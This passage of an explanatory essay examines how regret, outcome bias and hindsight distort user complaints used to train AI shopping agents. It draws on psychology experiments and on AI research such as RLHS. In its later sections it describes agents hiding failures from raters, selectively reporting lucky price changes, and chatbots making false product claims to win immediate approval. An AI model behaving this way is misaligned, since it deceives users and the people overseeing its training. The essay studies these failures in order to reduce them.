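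Changes of mind (C) fit the formula less well because it treats the values of the outcomes as fixed. Suppose the headphones were worth $250 to the user on Monday, but the user's car breaks down on Thursday and the repair bill makes them seem worth only $100. Buying was $70 better than not buying by Monday's values, but $80 worse by Thursday's. The user sincerely wishes the purchase undone, but the agent had only Monday's values to act on. People also stop wanting things they bought without any news, and in those cases even a perfect forecast of prices and car trouble would not have helped the agent.

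In D, where the headphones turned out to be heavy, the user's values may have stayed the same. The experience of wearing the headphones came later.

| Complaint | What changed after the purchase | Could the agent have known? |
|---|---|---|
| B, price drop | The user learned the next day's price | Only if the shop had announced the sale |
| Late parcel | The user learned that the delivery had failed | It could check the courier's record, but not foresee this delivery |
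| C, change of mind | The user's priorities shifted, with or without news | Only if the user had mentioned that they might |
| D, heavy pair | The user felt the weight and found that it mattered | The weight, from the listing; that it mattered to this user, only by asking |

D is the hardest to excuse because half of the missing information was on the product page. Asking the user might not have supplied the other half, though. A user who has never worn a heavy pair for three hours doesn't know whether 350 grams is too much, and may well answer "that's fine". When people discover a preference only through use, buying from a seller with free returns probably protects them better than asking another question.

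All of these users except the one with the late parcel feel regret in the broad sense of wishing they had chosen or instructed differently. Only B is regret as Bell, and Loomes and Sugden, modelled it.

### How the two feelings differ

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people separate regret from disappointment. Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues (2000), in *On bad decisions and discomfirmed expectancies*, review a study in which they asked participants to recall an intense episode of one or the other and to rate what they had felt, thought, done and wanted, on a scale from 1 to 9. These are some of the averages, all of which differed significantly between the groups:

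| | Regret | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that you should have known better | 7.32 | 5.75 |
| Felt like kicking yourself | 7.11 | 5.16 |
| Felt like correcting your mistake | 6.80 | 4.89 |
| Felt powerless | 5.84 | 7.08 |
| Felt like getting away from the situation | 5.47 | 6.16 |
| Wanted to undo the event | 7.71 | 6.89 |

People who feel regret tend to look for their own mistake, while disappointed people tend to feel that things were beyond their control. A message such as "I'm an idiot for not waiting" is therefore some evidence that the user isn't accusing the agent of anything. The evidence is weak because the group averages differ by less than two points, and the disappointed participants also agreed fairly strongly that they should have known better. Refund requests are even less informative, because a refund undoes the purchase and both groups badly wanted to undo what had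 happened.

### Who complains and who leaves

If regret directs attention to one's own choice and disappointment to what went wrong, the two should lead customers to act differently. Zeelenberg and Pieters tested this in 1999 with consumers who were dissatisfied with a service. In one condition, the consumers wished they had picked another provider. In the other, the service was worse than they had expected. The researchers measured both emotions and what the consumers did about them. Disappointment was associated with complaining to the provider and telling other people about the experience, while regret was associated with switching providers. The more regret people felt, the less they tended to talk about the experience. Zeelenberg and colleagues suggest that regretful customers feel responsible and would rather not tell others about a stupid choice.

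The link between regret and switching has held up reasonably well. *Beyond valence in customer dissatisfaction* (Zeelenberg and Pieters, 2004), a large survey of customers of failed services, found that regret over having chosen a service influenced what people did next, beyond the effect of their general bad feeling about it. *Is satisfaction a necessary and sufficient condition to avoid switching?*, a survey of 800 consumers about mobile phone services, found that regret after the purchase was the main predictor of the intention to switch. This is partly unsurprising, because a customer who wishes they had gone elsewhere already has an alternative in mind.

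The link between disappointment and complaining is less well supported. *The Effect of Customer Demotion on Consumer Affective and Behavioral Response* (2022) describes an experiment with scenarios about customers losing status in restaurant loyalty programmes. Disappointment led to intentions to switch, not to complain, and regret led to intentions to buy again. The result for regret makes sense if demoted customers regret having spent too little to keep their status, because they can repair that by eating there more often. On this reading, regret drives people to reverse whichever decision they regret, and switching is the most common way to reverse the choice of a provider.

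If the 1999 pattern carries over to AI agents, a complaint log will underrepresent pure regret. Suppose 100 users regret a purchase and another 100 are disappointed with one, and 10 of the regretful users and 40 of the disappointed ones complain. Regretful users would then make up half of the unhappy users but only a fifth of the complaints. The other 90 regretful users say nothing, and some of them stop using the agent. The complaints that do arrive still aren't a reliable record of the agent's errors, because disappointment can come from events outside its control, such as a snowstorm, as well as from a careless purchase.

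Regret can also get back into training when users leave without complaining, because some companies use signals of whether users stay, as Meta's chatbot team did. A shopping agent trained on return visits would score lower whenever a user left because of a price drop, and without a message, nobody could look into why the user left.

However, the pattern may not fully hold for AI agents. Customers in the 1990s complained to people, whereas a user can give an agent a thumbs-down with one click and no embarrassment. A user who regrets a choice can also blame the agent instead of themselves.

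### What makes regret stronger

The formula for regret has no term for blame, so the regret of Bell's user depends on what the alternative would have paid, regardless of whether the decision to buy was sensible or reckless. Zeelenberg and Pieters instead define regret as an emotion of self-blame, which a person feels only if they contributed to the outcome. Connolly and Zeelenberg (2002) combine the two views in *Regret in Decision Making*. Their decision justification theory divides regret into two components, one from comparing the outcome with the alternative and one from blaming oneself for having chosen badly.

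The shortfall is $50 both in B and in the version where a banner on the product page had announced tomorrow's sale, so the part of regret that comes from comparing outcomes is the same. But a user who ignored the banner has much more to blame themselves for. Self-blame therefore comes closer to a judgement about error, and someone reading complaints would learn more from "I should have seen it coming" than from "I could have saved $50". However, outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out, also affects self-blame, so people are not reliable judges of what they should have seen coming.

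Choices that are easy to justify bring less regret. Zeelenberg and Pieters cite Shefrin and Statman's comparison between shares in IBM and shares in an unconventional company. Investors put a loss on IBM down to an act of God, but blame themselves for an equal loss on the unconventional shares. Simonson found in 1992 that consumers asked to think about possible regret before choosing were more likely to pick conventional options such as brand names. Training an agent to avoid users' regret could have the same effect, leading it to favour a famous pair of headphones over an obscure pair that is better value, because users are less likely to feel foolish for buying the famous one.

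Doing something also tends to bring more regret than doing nothing, at least at first. Kahneman and Tversky described two stockbrokers who both lost a lot of money, one after making a trade and the other after deciding against one. Almost all participants thought the broker who traded would regret his decision more. Gilovich and Medvec later found that the pattern reverses in the long run, when people feel more regret about things they didn't do. People also try to undo regretted actions sooner and more often than regretted inactions.

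This skews the complaints about a shopping agent toward purchases and away from delays. If one agent buys today and the price falls by $60, while another waits and the price rises by $60, the loss is the same and neither agent could have foreseen it. But the first user has a purchase to return and regrets it immediately, within the days or weeks when people request refunds and dispute card charges. An agent trained on such complaints would learn to wait too often.

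Regret depends on seeing what the other option would have brought. Zeelenberg and Beattie showed this in 1997 with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money, such as 100 guilders, and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. All the participants were proposers, and in fact they played against a computer. After each offer was accepted, the researchers told the participant how much less they could have offered. Those who could have offered 10 guilders less felt more regret than those who could have offered 2 less, and they made lower offers to the next opponent. The difference in second offers disappeared once the researchers controlled for regret.

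None of these proposers could have known what their opponent would accept, so in that sense none had made a mistake. Without the feedback, each would have known only that their offer was accepted. Some of the change in their behaviour may have been sensible, because one opponent's limit is weak evidence of the next one's, but the statistical control suggests that the feeling caused much of the change.

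The equivalent for headphones is an email from the shop announcing the sale. An agent can also supply the comparison, such as by listing the pairs it rejected. Carmon, Wertenbroch and Zeelenberg found that choosing alone makes the rejected options more attractive, so asking the user to pick from a shortlist of three may cause some regret even without bad news. Hiding the shortlist would probably reduce complaints, but it would also remove the user's best chance of noticing that the agent had carelessly passed over a better pair.

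### When the agent did the choosing

If regret requires a decision of one's own, delegating the decision should weaken it. Experiments that compare choosing with having no choice support this. Zeelenberg and colleagues describe studies in which a person ended up with a poor outcome either by choosing it or through a random procedure. Participants attributed more regret to the person who had chosen and more disappointment to the person who hadn't. But their judgments of how happy the person would be did not depend on how the outcome came about. A thumbs-down is much closer to a report of unhappiness than to a report of regret, so it may hide the difference between regret and disappointment that a reader of complaints would want to see.

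Real regrets also depend on choice. Gilovich and Medvec asked people for the biggest regrets of their lives, and fewer than 5% of the answers were about outcomes caused by circumstances outside the person's control.

A user with an AI agent falls somewhere between the two conditions. They didn't pick the headphones, but they did pick the agent, write the instruction and perhaps approve the cart. The studies probably understate how readily a user will shift from blaming themselves to blaming the agent, because an agent can be careless and a random procedure can't. Landman gives a closer parallel, quoted by Zeelenberg and Pieters, in which the Tooth Fairy forgets a lost tooth and the child is disappointed while the parents feel regret. The user of an autonomous agent is in the child's position.

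This suggests that complaint rates will depend on how the user delegated, even when the error rate is constant. A user who approved the exact pair before the price fell chose it, and may keep quiet for the same reason as the regretful customers in 1999. A user who was asleep when the agent bought the same pair is more likely to blame the agent for the price drop. A company comparing complaints between the two modes could easily conclude that its agent shops worse when left alone. This prediction is an extrapolation from studies of lotteries and human service providers. A trial could test it by randomly assigning users to approve purchases or not, while keeping the purchases the same.

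Users can still feel regret after delegating a choice, but about the delegation rather than the choice itself. A user who asked for "the best ones" and dislikes the result (F) may regret having been so vague, or having used an agent at all. The user can remedy that kind of regret by making the next purchase themselves, which leaves no complaint.

### "Regret" in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, "regret" is a measure of performance that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. It is the gap between what an agent's policy (its way of choosing actions) achieves on average and what the best possible policy would achieve, usually added up over many attempts.

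With the headphone numbers, always buying today has zero regret in this sense, because no policy does better on average without knowing the future price. Always waiting loses an average of $4 per purchase, or $4,000 over 1,000 purchases. Yet if the agent always buys today, about 100 of the 1,000 users will see the price fall by $60 and wish they had waited. Technical regret is closer to agent error than to anything a user reports, because it depends on what the agent could have expected when it acted.

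The two meanings meet in Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They argue that people who compare two pieces of an AI system's work don't simply add up the rewards so far. Instead, people imagine how the work will continue and compare it with what the system could have done. The method they build on this idea, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), scores each step by its regret:

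regret = V*(situation) − Q(situation, step).

V* is the average value of acting optimally from that point on. Q is the average value of taking the step and then continuing as the system that produced the work normally does. Both include a penalty for straying from a reference model, but the example below omits this penalty. The probability that a person prefers one piece of work to another is σ(regret of the other − regret of this one), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability.

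In units of ten dollars, buying today has a regret of 0 and waiting has a regret of 0.4. The model then predicts that a person comparing the two will prefer buying today with probability σ(0.4), or about 60%. If we instead use the regret that a user would feel after the price has fallen, which is 5 for buying today and 0 for waiting, the same formula predicts the opposite preference, because the probability of preferring today's purchase is now σ(−5), or under 1%.

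Which of these describes real evaluators is an empirical question. Kim and colleagues describe one decision that happens to pay more but could easily have gone badly, and another that pays less but would have done well across the plausible alternatives. They hold that people often prefer the steadier decision, citing psychological research on how people imagine alternatives. If evaluators consistently did so, type B complaints would be rare. But in the ultimatum game, people compare their result with a single alternative they learned about afterwards, and change their behaviour because of it.

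RePO brought consistent gains on mathematical reasoning and on datasets of human preferences. Mathematics suits it because no outside event, such as a market move, comes between a step in a proof and the answer, so most of the uncertainty is about how the model will continue. That uncertainty makes it harder to locate an error. If an agent draws up a sensible shortlist of headphones and then buys the sponsored pair, as it usually does, the formula assigns regret to the shortlist as well as the purchase. This happens because Q includes the agent's usual next move, even though the purchase was the only mistake.

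## Why people blame an agent for bad luck

People often hold an agent responsible for a chance event, even when they can see exactly what the agent did. Two biases contribute to this. Outcome bias is giving an outcome more weight in judging a decision than it deserves as evidence about that decision. Hindsight bias is believing, after an event, that it was more predictable than it was. In headphone complaint B, where the price fell by $60 the day after the purchase, a user with outcome bias thinks the agent shopped badly because waiting would have saved money. A user with hindsight bias thinks anyone could have seen the sale coming. Believing that the sale was predictable easily leads to thinking the agent shopped badly, but people also show outcome bias about events that nobody could predict, such as the roll of a die.

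Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. Participants read an account of an unfamiliar conflict, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and several possible endings. Those who were also told how it had supposedly ended judged that ending more likely than the other participants did. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they still overestimated what they would have foreseen. Telling a reviewer to ignore the next day's price may therefore not help much.

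*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) is the founding study of outcome bias. In its five experiments, students read about medical decisions and monetary gambles, together with the results. They understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker. Even so, when the result was good, they rated the thinking as better, rated the decision maker as more competent, or were more willing to let that person decide for them.

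The first of those experiments had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it online with 692, showing each person either the good or the bad result instead of both. Ratings differed by between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect for psychology. The difference appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count when judging a decision.

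### When the outcome is good evidence

Judging by results is sometimes sensible. Suppose one agent in ten chooses headphones carelessly. Carefully chosen pairs break within a month 5% of the time, and carelessly chosen pairs 20% of the time. If all the user knows is that the pair broke, the probability that the agent was careless rises from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 31%.

A user who knows only that a product broke is right to think less of the agent that chose it, although the agent was probably still careful. But if the user can see from the log that the agent read the reviews and picked a reliable product, the user already knows it took care, and the breakage adds no information about that. Economists call this the informativeness principle: a principal should reward or penalise an agent only on signals that give information about what the agent did.

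Another argument concerns incentives. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses the example of a goldmine whose owner can't see whether the miner is working hard. Hard work costs the miner the equivalent of $10 and makes a $2,000 find more likely than a $500 one. A miner on a fixed wage has no reason to make the effort. Suppose hard work raises the chance of the larger find from 20% to 60%. A bonus for the larger find then makes the effort worthwhile if 40% of the bonus exceeds $10, which is true of any bonus above $25.

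The owner knows this and can be confident that the miner works hard, but must still refuse the bonus in the 40% of cases where hard work turns up little gold. If the owner paid the bonus anyway, the miner would have no reason to work. In *Why Blame?*, Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013) describe this as blame that is unjustified in the particular case but rational as a policy.

The same reasoning partly supports training AI agents on complaints. If engineers can't observe how careful an agent is, rewarding good outcomes over many purchases will still favour careful agents, because they have good outcomes more often, but the rewards will be very noisy. However, an AI agent can leave a far more detailed record than a miner, and where that record shows how carefully the agent worked, engineers no longer have this reason to penalise it for bad luck.

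### Blame for a roll of the die

Gurdal and colleagues tested whether people blame an agent when the agent clearly had no control over what happened. In this experiment and the others below, both principals and agents were people. In each round, an agent chose between a lottery and a safe amount for a principal, for example between a 25% chance of $30 and a certain $9. The experimenters then rolled a four-sided die in front of everyone, so the principal learned what the lottery would have paid even if the agent had chosen the safe amount.

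The principal could then divide up to $15 between this agent and another agent picked at random. Principals couldn't keep any of this money, so they gained nothing by being harsh. The second agent let the researchers separate blame from a bad mood, since a principal who was just irritated could have given both agents equally little.

Principals paid their agent less when the option the agent had passed over turned out better. They did this even after safe choices, when they received $9 however the die landed, and the difference was statistically significant in six of the seven rounds with enough data to compare. The principal's own loss might partly explain the lower payments after a losing lottery ticket, but there was no such loss after a safe choice. The quality of the agent's choice, judged before the roll, also affected the payment, but much less than the result did.

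Complaint B has the same structure as those safe choices. The user got the headphones and the bill they agreed to, and has since learned only that another choice would have turned out better.

Gurdal and colleagues suggest that people carry over a habit from ordinary life, where they rarely see how much thought an agent put into a decision and have to infer it from results. The pattern of judging agents by results persisted when the researchers made payments costly to the principals and when they extended the experiment from ten decisions to 25.

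### Visible effort and visible luck

When an agent chooses between a lottery and a safe amount, the principal may doubt how hard the agent thought. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, removed that doubt by using a form of effort the principal could count.

1. The principal starts with $7 and will win another $6 if a six-sided die shows a winning number. At first, only the number 1 wins.
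2. The agent starts with $13 and can buy the principal up to four more winning numbers at $0.50 each. These purchases are the agent's effort.
3. The computer rolls the die.
4. The principal sees how many numbers the agent bought and, in the basic version, whether the roll won.
5. The principal can cut the agent's earnings by up to $4, at a cost of $0.25 for each dollar cut.

The principal already knows how many numbers the agent bought, so they learn nothing more about the agent from the roll. Yet for the same effort, principals who won punished agents $0.67 less than those who lost. Each extra number the agent bought reduced the punishment by only $0.36. Good luck helped an agent nearly as much as buying two more numbers, or as much as a 1.4 standard deviation increase in effort.

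People may blame an agent for bad luck because they are upset about having just lost $6. Brownback and Kuhn checked this by letting 99 online participants who had no stake in the roll punish the agents. They had to pay for the punishment with their own money, and they were poorer than the agents they punished.

| | Principals | Uninvolved third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in punishment when the roll won | $0.67 | $0.28 |
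| Cut in punishment for each extra number bought | $0.36 | $0.20 |
| Rise in effort that would have helped the agent as much as a winning roll | 1.4 standard deviations | 1.4 standard deviations |
| Looked at the roll when looking was free | About 90% | 72% |
| Looked at the roll when they had to pay | 30% | 22% |

Third parties punished less overall than the principals did, but they gave luck the same weight relative to effort. Disappointment therefore can't be the whole explanation. A wish to even out earnings can't be either, because third parties were the poorest players and punishing made them poorer.

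Brownback and Kuhn think that luck changes what people believe about the agent. They showed another 100 people an agent's effort and luck in a single round and paid them for correctly guessing the agent's average effort over all 13 rounds. Guesses were 0.16 numbers higher after a winning roll, about as much as if the agent's visible effort had been a quarter of a standard deviation greater. Luck had a smaller effect on these guesses than on punishment, so beliefs may not explain all of its effect on punishment. But the result suggests that a user who was unlucky with one purchase will expect the agent to do worse on the next.

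Misplaced punishment also seems to have discouraged agents from trying. When an agent had bought fewer than four numbers, each dollar of punishment was followed by an increase of 0.12 in the numbers it bought in the next round. When the agent had already bought all four, and so could not have done any better, each dollar was followed by a drop of about 0.2.

### Who controls the information

In another version, principals saw the agent's effort but didn't see the roll until they had decided on the punishment. Each extra number bought reduced the punishment by $0.57 instead of $0.36. Brownback and Kuhn say in their introduction that this made punishment twice as responsive to effort, but by their own estimates the increase was 58%, and the evidence for it is only suggestive (p = 0.08). Hiding the roll stops people from punishing bad luck, since they don't know about it, but it is less certain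 that it also makes them respond more to effort.

When principals could choose whether to see the roll before deciding, and looking was free, nearly 90% looked, although they would have seen it a moment later anyway. They were most likely to look when the agent had bought either no numbers or all four, the easiest cases to judge on effort alone. Having the choice didn't make them fairer. In this version, each extra number the agent bought reduced the punishment by just $0.07, an amount the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

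Agents used the same choice much more shrewdly. When they could decide whether the principal saw the roll in advance, they revealed 85% of wins and 46% of losses. When showing a win cost them $0.25, 64% paid, which was worth it because a revealed win cut the punishment by about $0.44. Revealing a loss made little difference to the punishment, perhaps because principals who saw no result already suspected a loss.

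A shopping agent that reports back to its user is in a similar position. "I saved you $40 compared with yesterday's price" is a true statement about luck. An agent trained on approval would have reason to mention price changes that favored the user and omit those that didn't. The user would then give a better rating to the same quality of work.

### Professional reviewers

Evidence from medicine suggests that trained reviewers are biased by luck too, so a company may not avoid the problem by using them in place of members of the public. In 1991 Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the anaesthetic care in 21 cases where a patient had come to harm. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the proportion of reviewers who rated the care as appropriate by 31 percentage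 points. Changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28 points.

High stakes don't seem to remove the bias either. In *For What It's Worth*, van Ours (2025) studied mid-season manager replacements in Europe's five main football leagues between 2017 and 2025. Clubs tended to react to recent match results rather than to measures of how well the team had been playing. Some clubs may have known that the manager was unlucky and wanted to placate their fans, so this isn't as clean a test as the one with anaesthetists. Even in those cases, the manager lost the job over results that were partly due to luck.

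Companies that train AI systems often pay outside annotators to judge outputs, and might send them disputed purchases too. Annotators have some advantages, such as having no refund to gain, but they will probably show much the same bias as the user if they can see that the price fell the next day or that the user was furious.

### When the worse choice earns more praise

So far, outcome bias looks like noise that makes rewards less accurate. It can also favour the wrong choice systematically. Suppose an agent can buy from shop A or shop B, and the user's gain depends on which of five equally likely sales takes place that week. In tens of dollars, the gains are:

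| | Sale 1 | Sale 2 | Sale 3 | Sale 4 | Sale 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shop A** | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.2 |
| **Shop B** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 |

From smallest to largest, A's possible gains are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and B's are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose A, however much they dislike risk. But B turns out better in four weeks out of five. A user who sees both prices afterwards and complains whenever the other shop would have been cheaper will complain 80% of the time if the agent chooses A and 20% of the time if it chooses B.

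Loewenfeld (2024), in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, gives a model of this problem. For someone who values each extra dollar equally, the principal rewards the agent's choice if

λ × (its result − the other option's result) + (1 − λ) × (its average − the other option's average) > 0.

λ runs from 0, for a principal who considers only how good the choice was beforehand, to 1, for a principal who considers only the result. When the agent chooses A and one of the last four sales occurs, A's result is 1 lower than B's, but its average is 0.2 higher. The weighted sum is 0.2 − 1.2λ, which is positive only if λ is below one sixth. A principal with a higher λ will reward A one week in five and B four weeks in five, even though they sincerely agree that A was the better bet.

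Loewenfeld tested the idea in Toulouse with similar lotteries. In one example, the better lottery pays 11, 6 or 1 and the worse one pays 0, 10 or 5 in the same three cases, so the worse one pays more in two of them. After seeing the agent's choice and both results, each principal decided whether to give a €10 bonus to their own agent or to another one. The average principal was more likely to reward an agent for choosing the worse lottery. Among principals whose bonuses favoured one lottery over the other, 71% favoured the worse one, even though they picked the better one when choosing for themselves.

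Two comparisons link this to the results. When Loewenfeld rearranged the worse lottery's payoffs to 5, 0 and 10, so that the better lottery usually won, the bonuses favoured the better lottery. Principals who had to set the bonus before learning the results favoured it under both arrangements.

Loewenfeld estimates that the average principal puts 59% of the weight on the result, far above the one sixth that would be enough to favour shop B. Few principals are close to that average, though, since about two thirds appear to go entirely by the result and most of the rest appear to ignore it. The outcome-biased principals also tended to answer faster and to do worse on a test of whether people stop to check their first intuition. Thumbs-down buttons invite quick reactions, so the complaints they collect may be especially prone to this bias.

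Most of the agents in the experiment expected these perverse rewards, but a majority still chose the better lottery. Those who chose the worse one when they expected it to pay were mainly economics students and people who had scored well on the same test. An AI agent doesn't need to foresee which choice will be rewarded, because training adjusts it towards whatever its principals rewarded. It could learn to prefer shop B without representing why users complain about shop A.

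Part of the trouble is that a click doesn't record how much the user lost. Users of shop A fall short by $10 four times in five weeks, a total of $40, and users of shop B fall short by $50 once. If each complaint counted in proportion to the loss behind it, A would correctly rank ahead of B. Weighting complaints by regret might also put A ahead, since a user whose regret grows with the square of the shortfall regrets one miss of $50 more than four misses of $10. Counting all complaints equally puts B ahead instead, which creates the perverse incentive.

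The problem also depends on users finding out what the other shop charged, and many never do. Lab participants who hand out one-off bonuses also have little reason to think about the agent's next choice. In 2025, Loewenfeld designed a larger online experiment to address this, with repeated pairings and a chance for principals to revise their bonuses. The trial's registry entry listed no results as of February 2026.

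### Reviewing the log without the outcome

These experiments suggest that a company should care more about what the judge of a complaint can see than about who the judge is. Hiding the outcome removed the response to luck in Brownback and Kuhn's experiment and the perverse bonuses in Loewenfeld's. Brownback and Kuhn point out that most American states similarly bar jurors from learning whether a plaintiff has already received compensation.

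For a shopping agent, an outcome-blind review would divide the record roughly at the moment of purchase.

| Show the reviewer | Withhold |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions, in the original words, including any changes made before the purchase | Anything the user wrote afterwards |
| The pages the agent read, with the prices and delivery dates on display | Later prices and the courier's record |
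| What the agent told the user, and what the user approved | The complaint, refund request or card dispute |
| The order itself and the amount charged | The agent's own report on how things turned out |

A reviewer who hasn't seen the complaint can still spot error A, because the order includes the $230 charge. They can also spot E, as long as the log includes both the listing and the agent's claim about the battery. In B and C they will find nothing to object to. The review may help most with D, the heavy pair. A reviewer who knows about the complaint will find it obvious that the agent should have asked about weight, while one who doesn't can consider whether a careful shopper would have asked, when colour, folding and cable length also went unmentioned.

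If the company withholds the complaint from reviewers, it would also need to show them purchases that nobody complained about. Reviewers who only saw purchases that drew complaints would soon assume something had gone wrong each time, much as Brownback and Kuhn's principals seem to have assumed a loss when they saw no result. The company should also apply the same rule to every case, since reviewers who are allowed to see the outcome usually will, and agents who control whether it is shown will reveal the flattering ones.

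The method fails when the outcome is the only evidence of the agent's error. If the log omits the product listing, the reviewer sees a confident claim of 40 hours and has no reason to doubt it until the battery runs out after 20. The same problem arises with de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan's laptop charger if nobody recorded the wattage. Hindsight feedback, a rating given once the consequences are known or simulated, is meant for cases like these.

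Some carelessness also can't be seen in any single log. If 5% of all parcels arrive late, but 15% of those from one agent's favoured sellers do, that agent is probably choosing badly, even though each order looks reasonable on its own. A company can detect this by comparing late-delivery rates over many purchases, without showing reviewers the outcome of any individual order.

In other work, it is harder to separate the outcome from the work itself. Whether a program runs is a result, but it is also a fact about the code the agent wrote, so it would make no sense to hide it from a reviewer. Users' opinions of a new feature depend on much more than the code. The most useful distinction is between results that the agent's work determines and results that also depend on chance or other people, although many fall somewhere in between.

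One compromise is to review each case twice. The reviewer first records a verdict from the log alone, then learns the outcome and may change the verdict only by pointing to something the agent saw, or should have looked up, before it acted. A reviewer who learns that the battery died could then go back and check the listing. The second review would still be open to some hindsight bias, because a reviewer who knows about the sale may decide that last month's discounts were a clear warning. To check for this bias, the company could give the same log to someone who doesn't know about the sale and ask how likely a price cut looked.

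## When hindsight exposes a real error

Since luck sways even trained reviewers, a company might decide to ignore every complaint that arrives after the user has seen the outcome. The argument for this policy runs:

1. People who complain after the outcome are using information that the agent lacked when it acted.
2. A fair judge considers only what the agent could have known when it acted.
3. Therefore, complaints that arrive after the outcome should not count against the agent.

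The argument works for headphone complaint B, because nobody could have known that the price would fall the next day. The rule about fair judgement is also hard to dispute, and the definition of agent error already includes it. The weak point is the claim about information. In complaint E, the agent said the battery lasts 40 hours, and the user found out after a few days of listening that this was wrong, but the 20-hour figure was already in the listing when the agent made its claim.

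Some late complaints draw on facts nobody had at the time, and others on facts the agent had and the user didn't. A false claim that persuades the user can only come to light later, so a company that ignored all late complaints would lose nearly every complaint like E and leave the agent with the good rating that the claim earned.

### How early ratings reward false claims

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what an agent learns when the person rating it sees only part of what it does. In the main example, an agent installs software and the rater reads a log, but the agent can keep error messages out of the log. If the log shows a failed installation, the rater marks the agent down. If the log shows no attempt, the rater has to guess whether the agent never tried or hid a failure. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely will score that log above one with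 an error message, so the agent learns to hide its failures.

They prove a general version for cases where the true state of the world, which may depend partly on chance, fully determines what the rater sees. Training then favours whatever looks best given the rater's beliefs. If that differs from what is really best, the agent must show at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", it improves its ratings by making the rater overestimate it more. In "overjustification", it sacrifices real performance so that the rater won't underestimate it, like a student who spends a whole supervision meeting proving how hard they worked. In another of their examples, the agent hides bad luck and accepts a loss to reveal good luck, much as the human agents did in Brownback and Kuhn's dice game.

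A rating can go wrong even if the rater has seen everything the agent did, because the rater may still have to predict how things will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that an immediate rating mostly reflects this prediction, and that the agent can influence it. They compare two quantities, which in simplified form are

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ p(s) × U(s).

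Here s is a possible state of the world, such as a 20-hour or a 40-hour battery, and U(s) is what the user gains on average in that state, given what they go on to do. After talking to the agent, the user assigns probability b(s) to state s. A world model, which is an AI model that predicts outcomes without seeing the conversation, assigns it probability p(s).

Suppose the headphones cost $180 and are worth $250 to the user with a 40-hour battery but only $150 with a 20-hour one. Buying them gains the user $70 if the battery lasts 40 hours and loses $30 if it lasts 20. If the agent says 40 hours, the user is 95% sure of it and buys. The world model assigns a 95% probability to 20 hours.

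| | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent says 40 hours, user buys** | 65 | −25 |
| **Agent says 20 hours, user doesn't buy** | 0 | 0 |

A user who rates the agent on the spot prefers the false answer by a wide margin. In hindsight, the honest answer is better.

### Simulating what happens next

Companies could wait for real outcomes before asking for ratings, but that is slow and exposes people to the consequences of bad advice. Liang and colleagues propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), which simulates the consequences instead.

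1. A simulated user talks to a shop's chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A world model simulates what follows, such as whether the product has the feature the user needed.
3. The evaluator, who may be a person or another AI model, sees the conversation and the simulated outcome, and then picks the better of two shops.
4. Training adjusts the chatbot towards the behaviour that evaluators preferred, as usual.

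The chatbot can still influence what the user buys, but no longer what the user then discovers, even if the world model is inaccurate. If the world model wrongly predicted a 25-hour battery life, that would distort the training a little, but the chatbot would gain nothing by claiming 40 hours. It might still learn to exploit such errors in other ways, for example by recommending a brand whose reliability the world model overestimates.

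The simulation also has to run long enough. If rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, outcomes after step N can change the comparison between two agents by at most γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ), where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards possible in one step. With γ = 0.9 per day and rewards between 0 and 1, the unseen outcomes could change the comparison by up to 9 if the evaluator sees only the first day, but by less than 0.4 after a month.

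### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly in a virtual shop with ten kinds of product. In each conversation, the chatbot had a table with the price and eight features of each of three options. The table listed some features only as "not specified". The simulated user saw at most the prices and had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television.

They scored each conversation by its "true utility" to the user:

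- 0 if the user bought nothing
- −1 if the user bought something that failed the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any option that met the requirement, divided by the price the user paid.

In one example, television A costs $1,860 and television C costs $1,438, and both have 8K resolution. The listing for B, at $1,010, doesn't give a resolution. Buying C scores 1, and buying A scores 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the user that B was the cheapest 8K option, and the user bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

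In simulation, training a small language model on immediate ratings brought its average rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Hindsight training produced a much lower rating, 0.41, but a higher utility, 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small model itself replaced a world model about ten times larger.

The team then recruited 200 people online, and each shopped once with one of the two chatbots. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price, and saw replies the chatbot had generated beforehand. They decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

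| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

At the end of the conversation, users could hardly tell the two chatbots apart. Thumbs ratings collected then would have suggested that they were equally good, although one was losing its users money. Immediate ratings tracked true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot but showed no significant relation to it for the other. Early feedback is therefore more informative when the agent is honest, which makes it hard to use early feedback to test whether an agent is honest.

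### What the shoppers regretted

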